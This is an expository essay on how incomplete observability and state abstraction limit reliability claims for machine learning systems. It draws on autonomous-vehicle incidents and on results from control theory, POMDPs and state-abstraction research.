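# Limits of observability and abstraction in machine learning systems and their effect on reliability

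## Environment, observer and reliability

Machine learning systems are programs whose behaviour comes mostly from data rather than hand-written rules. People use them to drive cars, read medical scans, answer customers and operate other software. In these jobs, the systems act on surroundings that they measure only in part. Observability means that an observer can work out the condition of the surroundings from its observations over time. Abstraction is a mapping that treats several different conditions as one, as a bus timetable does with all Mondays. When observability is incomplete, or an abstraction drops a difference that matters, the system can fail in conditions that nobody considered, and testing may not reveal the problem beforehand.

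To build a learned system, developers typically start by collecting data, such as photographs of streets. In supervised learning, each photograph comes with the answer the developers want, such as "pedestrian". They choose an objective, usually a loss function, which is a formula that measures the model's errors on those examples. An algorithm then adjusts the model's numerical parameters, often millions or billions of them, to make the loss small. The trained model is a function from inputs to outputs. The developers measure its accuracy on a test set of examples kept out of training, then deploy it by connecting it to cameras, databases or brakes. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of US engineers and scientists, points out that even zero loss on the training data does not guarantee zero loss on the images that arrive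 after deployment.

### State, observation and representation

The state of an environment is everything in it at a given moment that can affect what happens next. For a car, this includes the positions and speeds of other road users, the grip of the road and the intentions of the cyclist ahead. An observation is the measurement or input that reaches an observer, such as a camera frame or a line in a log. It depends on the state, but two different states s and s′ can produce the same observation, written h(s) = h(s′), where h is the measuring process. No computation on that observation alone can then tell the two states apart.

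A representation is the form in which the observer stores an observation for further use, such as a list of detected objects with their classes and positions. The map φ from observations to representations can merge states that the measurement distinguished, because two different camera frames may yield the same list. A controller that uses only the current representation must treat states s and s′ alike whenever φ(h(s)) = φ(h(s′)). Later observations may distinguish the two states, for instance when a parked van drives off, but the car may have needed to brake before then.

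An observer here is whoever or whatever draws conclusions from observations. A learned system observes through its inputs, while its designers observe through datasets, tests and logs, so they miss different things. On a test track, the engineers know where they put the dummy pedestrian, but the car does not. The designers can also be the ones who miss something. *Reliability in Machine Learning*, by Grote, Genin and Sullivan, mentions models that classify disease from annotations in the margins of medical images. The annotations were in the models' inputs, but an accuracy figure on similar images would not have revealed to the designers that the models relied on them.

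Designers also have limited ability to observe the system itself. The National Academies' committee holds that nobody can currently find the gaps in a large neural network's training by inspecting its parameters, because the features inside it are too hard to interpret. *Measure*, guidance from the US standards institute NIST, allows for such limits by asking developers to document the risks that they will not or cannot measure.

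### Unobserved regions

An unobserved region is a set of states that a given observer cannot tell apart from others. A region can be unobserved for a car but visible to its engineer, or the reverse. Such regions arise because nobody measures the difference between the states, because a representation treats them as the same, or because nobody listed the situation as a possibility.

A car's camera receives no light from a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van, so it produces the same image whether or not the pedestrian is there. Something close to this happened in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), records that a child ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school and that a driverless Waymo car struck the child, who had minor injuries according to the company. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation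 After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports the company's account that the car detected the child and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. On that account, the car reacted once it could detect the child. But even a driver who could not see behind the SUV could have judged that a child was more likely to be there than on a motorway, because it was drop-off time and there were, according to NHTSA, other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles in the vicinity.

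Merging works differently, because the measurement may well contain a difference that the label discards. Suppose the designers of a road-surface classifier give it three labels, "dry", "wet" and "snow". The classifier will probably label a thin film of ice "wet", even if ice looks slightly different from water in the camera image. This loss is serious for braking. Stopping distance on a level road, excluding reaction time, is v²/(2μg), where v is the speed, μ the friction coefficient between tyre and road, and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 50 km/h, the stopping distance is about 20 metres with a coefficient of 0.5, plausible for wet asphalt, and about 98 metres with a coefficient of 0.1, plausible for ice. A planner that receives only the label "wet" will keep the same gap in both cases.

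A lorry carrying traffic lights is an example of an unlisted situation. In 2021 a Tesla driver posted a video of one, and the AI Incident Database's *Tesla FSD Misidentified Truck Hauling Traffic Lights as Trail of Traffic Lights* describes how the car's software mistook the unlit lights on the lorry for a constant trail of signals along the highway. Nothing was hidden from the camera. Lorries and traffic lights are both common, but the combination was unusual. Accounts of the consequences differ. Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, write that the driving software disengaged, whereas Futurism's *Who put all these traffic lights in the middle of the road?* reports that the car carried on without any apparent attempt to brake.

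Elhafsi and colleagues rebuilt the situation in a driving simulator, along with scenes in which a billboard showed a picture of a stop sign. In all their edge cases, the simulated car stopped somewhere unsafe, such as the middle of an intersection or a freeway. They had written the car's planner themselves, and it obeyed any sign or light that the detector reported. The experiment therefore shows how the failure happens but gives little evidence of how often it happens in real cars.

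The boundary between merging and not listing is blurry. Elhafsi and colleagues observe that common driving datasets do not distinguish working traffic lights from lights that a driver should disregard, so once somebody has thought of the lorry, it looks like one more merged label. I would still distinguish the two by what designers can do about them.

Engineers can add a sensor to measure a difference the system misses, and they can split a label that is too broad. They can do neither for a situation nobody has listed until somebody thinks of it or encounters it on the road.

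### What reliability means, and what it leaves out

Reliability is the probability that a system does what its users require for a stated time under stated conditions. This wording follows the international standard adopted in NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), which defines reliability as the ability to perform without failure for a given interval under given conditions. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, add that a reliability claim is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence.

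The definition of failure has to cover the whole system. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. A language model presents the procedure as current, a technician follows it, and the repair goes wrong although no single component appears to have failed. (Behaviour that belongs to a whole in this way, and that nobody specified for any part, goes by the name of emergent behaviour.)

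Test accuracy is a narrower measure, the share of test examples that the model gets right. It doesn't cover a span of time, and it applies only to the conditions that produced the examples. It also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. For example, two software agents might each complete 90% of their tasks. One always succeeds on the same 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest, while the other has a 10% chance of failing on any task. Users can learn which tasks not to give the first agent, but they can't predict when the second will fail.

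Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this difference. They run each task several times and score consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. A task on which the agent always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one on which it succeeds half the time scores 0. The first agent above would average 1 and the second, over many runs, 0.64. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, one of general assistant tasks and one of simulated customer service. Accuracy rose considerably over those releases, but the overall reliability score rose only a little, and barely at all on the assistant tasks. This shows that accuracy can improve much more than measured reliability in current systems, though the evidence comes from only two benchmarks with one software set-up each. The reliability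 score is also an average of measures of consistency, robustness and how well an agent's stated confidence matches its success, not a probability of failure-free operation.

Robustness is the ability to maintain performance when circumstances vary. The textbook chapter *Safety* gives a common formal definition for a model f: f(x) = f(x′) whenever the distance between inputs x and x′ is less than some small ε. Whether a model meets this definition depends on how distance is defined. A model may be stable under slight blur and still fail when a sign is tilted. A stable model can also be wrong, as when a classifier labels ice "wet" in every light.

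Safety is about harm, so a more reliable system is not always a safer one. The same chapter takes an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, a pressure tank full of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank more reliable because it bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A thin-walled tank with a relief valve can be safer than a thick-walled tank. Conversely, a car that never leaves the garage is quite safe but completely unreliable as transport.

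### A thousand decisions

Small error rates compound over many decisions. If a system decides correctly 99.9% of the time and its decisions are independent, the chance of it making 1,000 decisions without an error is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. To raise that to 99%, the system would need an error rate of about one in 100,000 per decision.

Independence is a strong assumption. If one trip in a thousand is icy, and the car makes all 1,000 of its decisions wrongly on that trip but no errors on the others, the success rate per decision is still 99.9%, and 99.9% of trips are free of error. If instead every trip contains exactly one error, at an unpredictable moment, the rate per decision is again 99.9%, but no trip is free of error. A success rate of 99.9% per decision is therefore compatible with any share of error-free trips from 0 to 99.9%.

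Unobserved regions are one reason to expect errors to cluster, because a single hidden condition can spoil many decisions at once. This undermines backup systems in particular. Two detectors that each miss one obstacle in 1,000 would both miss one in a million if their errors were independent, but one in 1,000 if the same blind spot caused all their misses. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the reliabilities of components without grounds for assuming that they fail independently, and they cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended strongly to fail together.

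### The conditions behind a claim

A system's operating domain is the set of stated conditions under which it is meant to work. For a self-driving car, the domain might be dry freeways in daylight, which the National Academies give as an example of the possible restrictions on highly automated driving. A domain is itself an abstraction that leaves out details, so "dry freeway in daylight" also includes a freeway on which a lorry is carrying a load of traffic lights.

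Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions that produced the training or test data and those the system meets in use. Statisticians can guarantee that accuracy on a large test set will probably be close to accuracy on future cases, provided that both come from the same distribution and that the designers did not use the test set to choose the model. Grote and colleagues stress that this guarantee no longer holds once the distribution changes. The distribution may change by itself, as when the virus behind COVID-19 mutated and early symptoms stopped being useful for prediction, or the system may change it, as when a financial model moves the market it forecasts. Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter (2022), in *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems*, note that real deployments often violate the assumption of identical distributions, and that systems can fail in more ways in open settings.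 For example, a cleaning robot in a park has to cope with weather and seasons, unlike one in a flat.

Engineers check systems in two ways that are easy to confuse. Verification shows, by proof or exhaustive check, that a system meets a written specification. Validation shows that the specification and its assumptions fit the real need and the real environment. After a Waymo robotaxi hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, Waymo's position was that the car performed exactly as planned, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026). Even a proof that the software follows its plan would not show whether 17 mph is a sensible speed for passing double-parked cars outside a school at drop-off time, which is a question of validation.

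### The argument

These definitions allow a precise statement of why incomplete observation should limit claims of reliability:

1. No observer can tell all relevant states apart.
2. Some of the states that an observer confuses lead to different outcomes.
3. What the observer has observed does not fix behaviour in those states.
4. Therefore a claim of reliability holds only under assumptions about those states.

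The first premise is hard to dispute for a car in traffic. It is much weaker in an environment that people have fully mapped and modelled, which the National Academies' committee calls a closed world. A chess program, for example, has the whole board in its input. Designers can therefore weaken the premise by restricting where the system operates, but this makes the system less useful.

The second premise is needed because failing to distinguish two situations is usually harmless. A self-driving car can safely ignore the colour of a pedestrian's coat, and a good abstraction leaves out only differences like this. The dispute is over whether anyone can know in advance which differences are safe to ignore.

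The third premise has a different meaning for each observer. The car responds identically to the empty street and to the street with a hidden child, so its sensor record does not determine the outcome. For the designers, two trained models can give the same outputs on every test case but different outputs for the lorry, so the test results do not determine which behaviour they will get. Models often do well on unfamiliar inputs, and the premise is only that the observations do not guarantee this. Inferring that a model will do well requires something further, such as a belief that new cases resemble old ones.

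Bridges, too, are reliable only under assumptions, such as those about loads and steel, so depending on assumptions does not make learned systems unreliable. But the assumptions behind learned systems are often harder to state and check. A bridge engineer writes down the maximum load. For many learned models, as the National Academies' committee observes, the range of environments is defined only implicitly, by whatever the training or test data happened to contain, and those data were often collected for another purpose. An operator can check whether the road is dry and the sun is up, but has no comparable way to check whether today's traffic contains something that the dataset lacked.

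## States that measurements cannot tell apart

Two states that give the same observation now may give different observations later. Whether they do depends on what the sensors measure and how the state changes. *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (1960), by the control theorist Rudolf Kalman, presents an exact test for whether an observer can tell such states apart in one simple class of systems.

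### Kalman's rank test

In a linear system, the state is a list of n numbers, x, and each time step multiplies it by a fixed matrix F. The sensors report y, which is x multiplied by another fixed matrix H:

x(t+1) = F x(t)

y(t) = H x(t)

The engineer knows F and H but not the starting state x(0). The system is observable if the readings y(0), y(1), y(2) and so on determine x(0), which in turn determines every later state.

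Each reading is a linear function of the starting state: y(0) = Hx(0), y(1) = HFx(0), y(2) = HF²x(0), and so on. Kalman's test stacks the first n of these matrices, from H to HFⁿ⁻¹, into one tall matrix M. The system is observable exactly when M has rank n, which means that only z = 0 satisfies Mz = 0. If a nonzero z also satisfied it, the starting states x(0) and x(0) + z would produce identical readings at every step. The first n matrices are enough because, by the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, Fⁿ is a weighted sum of lower powers of F, so later readings are combinations of the first n and add no information about the starting state.

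A car moving at constant speed along a straight road has a state made up of its position p and velocity v. After a time step of length Δ, the position is p + vΔ and the velocity is still v, so F has the rows (1, Δ) and (0, 1). If a sensor measures position, H = (1, 0), and M has the rows (1, 0) and (1, Δ). M has rank 2, so the observer can recover both numbers. The first reading, y(0), is p, and v is (y(1) − y(0))/Δ.

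For a sensor that measures only speed, H = (0, 1). HF is also (0, 1), so M has two identical rows and rank 1. The vector z = (1, 0) satisfies Mz = 0, so a car one metre further along the road gives the same speed readings, however long the observer waits.

A driver can estimate the car's position by adding up the distance travelled according to the speedometer, but this requires a known starting point, which the speedometer does not supply. Errors also accumulate. A speedometer that reads 0.1 m/s too high puts the estimate 60 metres out after ten minutes. Whether that matters depends on the task, since stopping at a line requires knowing the position but cruise control does not.

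The rank test also assumes perfect readings. Suppose each position reading has an independent error of about 0.5 metres (one standard deviation), and the readings come 0.1 seconds apart. A velocity calculated from two consecutive readings has an error of about 7 m/s, which makes it useless in town even though the system passes the test. Fitting a straight line through eleven readings over a full second cuts the error to about 0.5 m/s if the car holds its speed for that second. If the car is braking, the calculated velocity is wrong and the small error estimate is misleading. Taking readings over a longer time helps only to the extent that the assumed model of motion is correct.

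### Belief states

Kalman's test suits positions and velocities, but many hidden facts about a street are of another kind. A police officer's order to stop either stands or has ended, and nobody in the car can predict exactly when it will end. Researchers usually describe such problems with a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In *Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (1998), a paper that did much to bring the model into AI research, Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra build it from these parts:

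- a set of states s, a set of actions a and a set of observations o;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- observation probabilities Z(o | s′, a), the chance of observation o when action a has led to s′;
- a reward r(s, a) for each action in each state.

A full problem also needs a starting belief and a horizon, which is the number of steps that count. A belief state b gives each state a probability, taking into account all the actions and observations so far. After action a and observation o, the update has three steps:

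1. Predict. For each state s′, add up b(s) × P(s′ | s, a) over all the states s that might have come before it.
2. Weigh. Multiply the result for each s′ by Z(o | s′, a), so that states under which the observation was likely gain weight.
3. Normalise. Divide by the total, so that the probabilities again add up to 1.

If the model is correct, nothing else in the history can improve the decision, as Karl Johan Åström showed in 1965. The best policy is therefore a function from beliefs to actions. A policy that uses only the latest observation throws away whatever the earlier ones contributed. (For linear systems with normally distributed noise, the well-known Kalman filter carries out the same update and stores the belief as an average and a spread.)

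### An order that outlasts the view of the officer

Suppose an officer at a junction signals a car to stop, and a bus then blocks the car's view of the officer. The two relevant states are that the order still stands and that it has ended. The car's belief that it stands starts at 1. Suppose also that a standing order has a 0.05 probability of ending in any second, so orders last 20 seconds on average. Because the side of the bus looks the same in both states, the weighing step changes nothing, and each second multiplies the belief by 0.95. After four seconds, the belief is 0.95⁴, or about 0.81.

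The bus and the rest of the cross traffic then move on, but the officer is now hidden behind something else, so the junction looks clear. A policy that uses only the current view receives an image with no traffic and no officer, so it must respond as it would at any empty junction and drive on.

A clear junction is some evidence that the order has ended. If a clear junction is three times as likely after an order ends as during one, the odds that the order still stands fall from about 4.4 to 1 to about 1.5 to 1, or from a probability of 0.81 to 0.59. The car should still wait, because driving on would be better only if disobeying the officer were less than about two thirds as bad as waiting unnecessarily.

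These figures depend on the assumed rate. If the designers had assumed that an order has a 0.5 probability of ending each second, the same arithmetic would have given 0.06 after four seconds and 0.02 once the junction cleared. Real orders probably do not end at a constant rate, since officers tend to hold one stream of traffic for a while and then release it. So a car can keep a belief state and still drive off too early because the transition probabilities behind the belief are wrong.

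A Waymo robotaxi had a collision in similar circumstances on 8 May 2026. According to the car-news site AutoSpies's summary of Waymo's filing for recall 26E087, officers were directing traffic by hand, and the robotaxi stopped when one signalled it to. Cross traffic briefly blocked its view of the officer. The junction looked clear, and the robotaxi moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

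Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces a report by Waymo that is probably about the same collision, although the public copy withholds the day in May. Waymo places the crash in Austin, Texas, and adds that an officer had directed the other car into the junction. The robotaxi slowed to yield, but the two cars touched at the front corners, at a listed speed of 8 mph. Waymo reported no injuries. It also listed the robotaxi as within its operating domain, so the system was meant to handle a junction under police direction.

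The other car was also hidden. Officers often stop one stream of traffic because they are about to wave another through, so a standing order to stop is not only legally binding but also evidence of vehicles that the sensors cannot detect. A system that kept the order in its belief would have had a reason to expect the car behind the obstruction.

The public account does not show which internal mechanism failed in the robotaxi, and several different failures would look the same from the pavement. AutoSpies says the car "forgot" the order, but that is its own paraphrase. The software may have stored the order and let it expire too soon, or treated the departure of the cross traffic as a release. It may have taken a gesture from another officer at the junction as permission. It may also have stopped for the cross traffic and never registered an order.

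An earlier Waymo recall shows why outward behaviour is a poor guide to the underlying fault. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), robotaxis that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again while its red lights were still flashing. The filing's description of the defect refers to features that Waymo had built in to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. This suggests that the cause was a deliberate rule with a bad side effect rather than a lost observation, although in both cases a stationary car moves off too early.

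Waymo's repair is weak evidence about what went wrong at the junction. The company sent out a software update between mid-September and 6 November and filed the recall on 19 November, together with one about closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the number of vehicles as 4,488, apparently the entire fleet. If new software alone can solve the problem, the existing sensors had already collected enough information and the fault lay in how it was used. It is not yet known whether the update does solve the problem. A Waymo spokesperson told Engadget (*Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*) that the aim was to "strengthen" how the cars handle junctions with manual traffic control, which does not explain the fault. The school-bus remedy is a reason for caution. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed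 freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times) reports that NHTSA is investigating whether that update failed, because most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed it.

### The pedestrian under the car

Investigators could say much more about a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 because they had access to the vehicle's logs. Cruise, then a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm's January 2024 report included a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

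A car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her and stopped with her underneath. Its software classified the crash as a side impact. The car was designed to pull over after such an impact, so it drove towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet and reaching over 7 mph. Exponent found that a wide-angle camera on the left side had her feet and lower legs in view throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified them as part of a person nor tracked them.

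In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), the safety engineer Philip Koopman concludes from the investigation, among other lessons, that a car needs an accurate model of the scene after a collision before it moves. He also discusses the "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for the safe stop that an automated car should reach when something goes wrong. Pulling over is usually a sensible way to reach it, but Koopman argues that it is inadequate in a complicated situation such as this one, where the movement itself did harm.

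A car could use a belief update to estimate where a person is without any view of them. Suppose a pedestrian whom the car has just hit ends up beneath it with probability 0.2 and beside or in front of it with probability 0.8. The sensors cannot detect anyone under the car, but they detect 95% of people around it. If they then detect nobody, the probability that the pedestrian is underneath rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05), or about 0.83. The lack of a detection is evidence because the pedestrian must still be in one of those places. A tracker that deletes whatever it no longer detects would instead represent the pedestrian as gone.

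This only partly describes what happened in San Francisco. The legs were in the camera image, so the failure was partly one of recognition and partly one of misclassifying the collision. A belief update that started from "side impact" would also have gone wrong. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that a car would stay still after a similar crash. Staying still is a good action when the car cannot determine whether somebody is underneath, because it is acceptable in either case.

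### How hard planning and learning can be

Updating a belief over a short list of states takes only easy arithmetic, but choosing the best action for every possible belief is much harder because a plan must cover every possible sequence of observations. With only two actions and two possible observations, a five-step plan specifies an action at 31 points, so there are 2³¹ possible plans (about two billion), and for ten steps there are 2¹⁰²³.

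Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that planning over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete when the planner can observe the state only partly. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in that class, and most computer scientists believe that no algorithm solves them in polynomial time, even one that avoids checking every plan. When the planner can observe the state, working backwards from the last step finds the best plan in polynomial time.

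The proof turns a logic puzzle into a planning problem. In the puzzle, a player and a random device take turns setting variables to true or false, and the player must make every clause true. In the planning problem, a random draw selects one clause at the start, and the planner is penalized if that clause is false. Since no observation reveals the draw, the planner must satisfy every clause to be sure of avoiding the penalty. A planner who could see the draw would only need to satisfy the selected clause.

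The theorem assumes that the planner has a complete and correct model, that the horizon is no longer than the number of states, and that the plan must be exactly optimal. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) showed in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* that, without a limit on the horizon, no algorithm can always decide whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold. They started from a known result that the same kind of question is undecidable for machines that read a string of symbols and change state at random, where the question is whether some string makes the machine accept with more than a given probability. If observations carry no information, a plan is just a string of actions, so the planning problem is undecidable too.

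If discounting makes each step count 1% less than the one before it, everything beyond about the 460th step adds up to less than 1% of the largest possible total. A planner can ignore those steps and still calculate the best achievable value to within that margin. The remaining problem is finite and therefore decidable, though it may be enormous.

Both theorems are about planning with a known model. A learner that has to discover the model by trial and error faces a further difficulty. Suppose a combination lock has six digits and a light that comes on only if all six are right. With a million possible codes, the learner will need about 500,000 attempts on average. If the lock clicked after each correct digit, 60 attempts would be enough. In general, with A actions and a sequence of length L, the number of attempts needed without the clicks is proportional to A to the power L. *PAC Reinforcement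 Learning with Rich Observations* (Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford, 2016) uses this kind of construction to show that learning in a general POMDP can require exponentially many samples.

All of these results concern the worst case. They rule out a method that handles every partially observable problem efficiently, but they do not show that a particular problem, such as driving past a parked van, is hard. Driving does not have the structure of a logic puzzle, and a car needs a good plan for the next few seconds, not an optimal plan for all time. Designers of complex systems still have to use approximations, and the general theory does not guarantee how good those are. That assurance has to come from the structure of the particular problem or from tests.

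### Memory, looking and extra sensors

In practice, memory often helps a great deal. The Atari game Pong has the same structure as the car on the straight road, because a single frame shows the ball's position but not its speed or direction. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, made the game harder by blanking the screen with probability one half at each step. With four frames of history, a player would have fewer than two visible frames about 31% of the time, and with ten frames about 1% of the time. They compared a network that received the last ten frames at once to a recurrent network that received one frame at a time and carried a summary forward. The recurrent network played about as well, so it had learned to store what it needed.

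Hausknecht and Stone also trained networks on the normal game and then blanked the screen during testing. The recurrent network's performance declined, but less than the standard network's. They found no systematic advantage for recurrence in learning the games. Memory lets a system store observations, but the system still has to learn during training which ones to keep and for how long. If a car's training data seldom included officers disappearing behind buses, the car might never use its memory to keep track of a hidden officer, even if that memory is large.

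A system can also act to gain information. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a person facing two doors, one of which has a tiger behind it. Opening the tiger's door loses 100 points and opening the other gains 10. Listening loses 1 point and indicates the correct door 85% of the time. Opening a door after listening once has an expected value of 8.5 − 15, or −6.5. If a second round of listening agrees with the first, the probability of having the right door rises to 0.97 and the expected value to about +6.7. Listening twice is therefore worthwhile, even though it does not change what is behind the doors. A car also acts to gain information when it edges forward to see past a parked lorry or waits for a bus to pass, though such actions can be dangerous on a road.

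Adding a sensor can solve the problem directly, but only if it distinguishes states that the existing sensors cannot. Adding a satellite position fix to the speedometer adds the row (1, 0) to H and raises the rank of M from 1 to 2. A sensor underneath a robotaxi could detect a person whom the roof sensors cannot. A second camera beside the first, or a laser scanner on the same roof, would be blocked by the same bus. A new measurement also does not help if the software later discards the difference when it sorts the scene into categories.

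### When observations reveal enough

*When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) defines a condition under which observations are informative enough to avoid the worst cases. A problem is weakly revealing if its matrix of observation probabilities, with one column for each state, has a smallest singular value of at least some positive number α. This condition is related to Kalman's rank condition. It allows two states to share many individual observations, but requires that no two different beliefs lead to nearly the same distribution of observations. Under this condition, the paper's algorithm learns a near-optimal policy from a number of samples that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and with 1/α.

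Suppose, for example, that at each step the car has a clear view of the officer at the junction with probability q, independently of everything else, and that a clear view shows whether the order stands. The column for "stands" is then (q, 0, 1 − q) and the column for "ended" is (0, q, 1 − q), where the last entry in each is the probability of a blocked view. The smallest singular value of this matrix is q. A car with a clear view 40% of the time therefore has α = 0.4, and one that never has a clear view has α = 0 and no guarantee.

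An algorithm that needs few samples can still be slow to run. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, show that under a closely related condition the belief gradually stops depending on where it started, so a planner can work from a short window of recent actions and observations. In the example, one clear view makes everything before it irrelevant, and at q = 0.4 the chance of ten blocked views in a row is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. A second 2022 paper by the same researchers extends the approach to learning.

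Quasipolynomial algorithms are faster than exponential ones but still slow. For a problem of size 1,000, a running time of n to the power log₂ n is about 10³⁰ steps, compared with about 10³⁰¹ for 2ⁿ and 10⁹ for n³. The three also proved, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that no algorithm can do fundamentally better in general. Their result explains why short memories can be sufficient, but it is not a practical method for planning.

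The example also assumes that each view is blocked or clear independently of the last, which is not true on real roads. A bus that is in the way now will probably still be in the way a tenth of a second later, so the state has to include the bus. "Order stands, bus in the way" and "order ended, bus in the way" then have identical columns, and α is zero. Liu and colleagues have a version of their condition for this case, which uses the observations from m consecutive steps, much as Kalman's test stacks successive readings. The number of samples required can grow exponentially with m, and longer obstructions need a larger m. The guarantee also does not help with a decision that the car must make before the bus has moved.

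Developers can avoid part of the difficulty during training, when they often have more information than the system will have in use. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Learning in POMDPs Is Sample-Efficient with Hindsight Observability*, prove that a learner that is given the hidden states after each training episode needs only polynomially many samples, even if the observations reveal little. A simulator or a rooftop camera above a test track can supply such information. A popular shortcut is to train an expert policy on the full state and then train a second policy to imitate it from the observations alone.

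A learner that imitates an expert with more information may not learn caution. An expert that knows whether a child is behind the van slows down only when there is one, so it never demonstrates caution. The imitator receives identical images, labelled "drive on" in most cases and "brake" in a few, and may learn to drive on. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi et al., 2025) compared imitation with ordinary trial-and-error learning on simulated walking robots. Which did better depended mainly on how random the underlying motion was, and the best expert was not always the best one to imitate.

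The theorems that guarantee efficient learning or planning depend on conditions that someone has to check for a real system. To estimate how often a car's sensor readings are enough to determine whether an officer's order is still in effect, engineers need recordings for which they know the answer independently, for example from staged junctions with an actor as the officer. The car's own logs cannot provide this answer because they contain the same blocked views. The estimate applies to junctions and obstructions like the staged ones.

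## Distinctions that a representation leaves out

Software can discard a difference that the sensors measured, as the road-surface classifier does when it labels ice "wet". But when a bus blocks the car's view of a police officer, the sensors never capture the missing information.

A state abstraction is a function φ that maps every state s to an abstract state φ(s), and maps at least some different states to the same abstract state. The theory usually assumes that the system starts with the complete state, but a real system starts with observations, or a belief state computed from them, and φ can merge those in the same way.

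A discarded difference is easier to restore than one that the sensors never measured, because the recorded inputs still contain it and engineers need only change φ. Until they do, it affects the planner in the same way as an unmeasured difference. Merging states can also turn a fully observed problem into a partially observed one. For example, if the label "wet" covers both water and ice, it is not enough to predict how slippery the road will be in an hour, because that depends on which of the two is there now.

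### When merging costs nothing

The standard theory uses Markov decision processes, which are the planning problems of the previous section except that the planner can observe the state. The optimal value of an action, Q*(s, a), is the total reward a planner can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

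Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, defined five rules for merging. Two states may share an abstract state if they have:

1. the same reward for every action, and the same probability of moving into each abstract state;
2. the same value for every action, whatever policy the system follows afterwards;
3. the same optimal value for every action;
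4. the same best action, with the same value;
5. the same best action.

The list runs from the strictest rule to the loosest. After merging, a planner averages the rewards and transitions of the states in each group, solves the smaller problem and applies the solution to the original one. Walsh, Li and Littman report in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* that this solution is optimal under any of the first four rules. Under rule 5 it can be suboptimal, even though the merged states have the same optimal action.

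Suppose two roads lead into town and each has a queue. On both roads the best action is to wait, so rule 5 allows a planner to merge the queues. One queue lasts 2 minutes and the other 20, but the road with the shorter queue takes 3 minutes longer to reach. In the merged model every queue lasts 11 minutes, so the planner picks the nearer road and spends 20 minutes instead of 5. The planner makes its mistake at the fork, where it needed to know how long each queue would last, and not in the merged states, where waiting is still the best action.

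Rule 4 avoids this error, but Walsh and colleagues note that under it Q-learning, a common method that estimates action values by trial and error, may never settle on an answer unless the system keeps choosing its actions in a fixed way while it learns. Rules 1 to 3 do not have this problem.

Harmless merging can greatly shrink a problem. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, give the example of a grid, ten squares high and four wide, in which a system can move left, right or up and earns a reward only at the top. The system's column doesn't affect the reward it can earn, so merging the squares in each row reduces 40 states to 10 without loss. If the grid were a million squares wide, 10 states would still be enough.

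### Merging states that are nearly alike

Exact matches are rare outside such examples. Abel and colleagues also generated a random problem with 100 states and found no two with identical optimal values, so exact merging saved nothing. They therefore studied a looser version of rule 3, which merges states if their optimal values differ by at most ε for every action. With rewards between 0 and 1, they proved that the resulting policy loses at most

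2ε / (1 − γ)²

compared with the best policy, from any starting state.

In the proof, action values computed in the merged model are wrong by up to ε/(1 − γ), because an error in the value of one state feeds into the values of the states that lead to it. The planner may overrate a bad action and underrate the best one, each by that amount, so a single choice can reduce the expected return by 2ε/(1 − γ). It can make such a choice at every step, so the discounted losses can add up to 2ε/(1 − γ)².

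With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 2. The largest possible total reward is 1/(1 − γ), or 10, so the loss is at most a fifth of that. With the same ε and γ = 0.99, the bound is 200, but the largest possible total is only 100, so the bound guarantees nothing. This value of γ is realistic. For a car that makes ten decisions a second, it gives most of the weight to rewards in roughly the next ten seconds. To guarantee a loss of no more than 1% of the possible total, the car's designers would have to keep ε below 0.00005.

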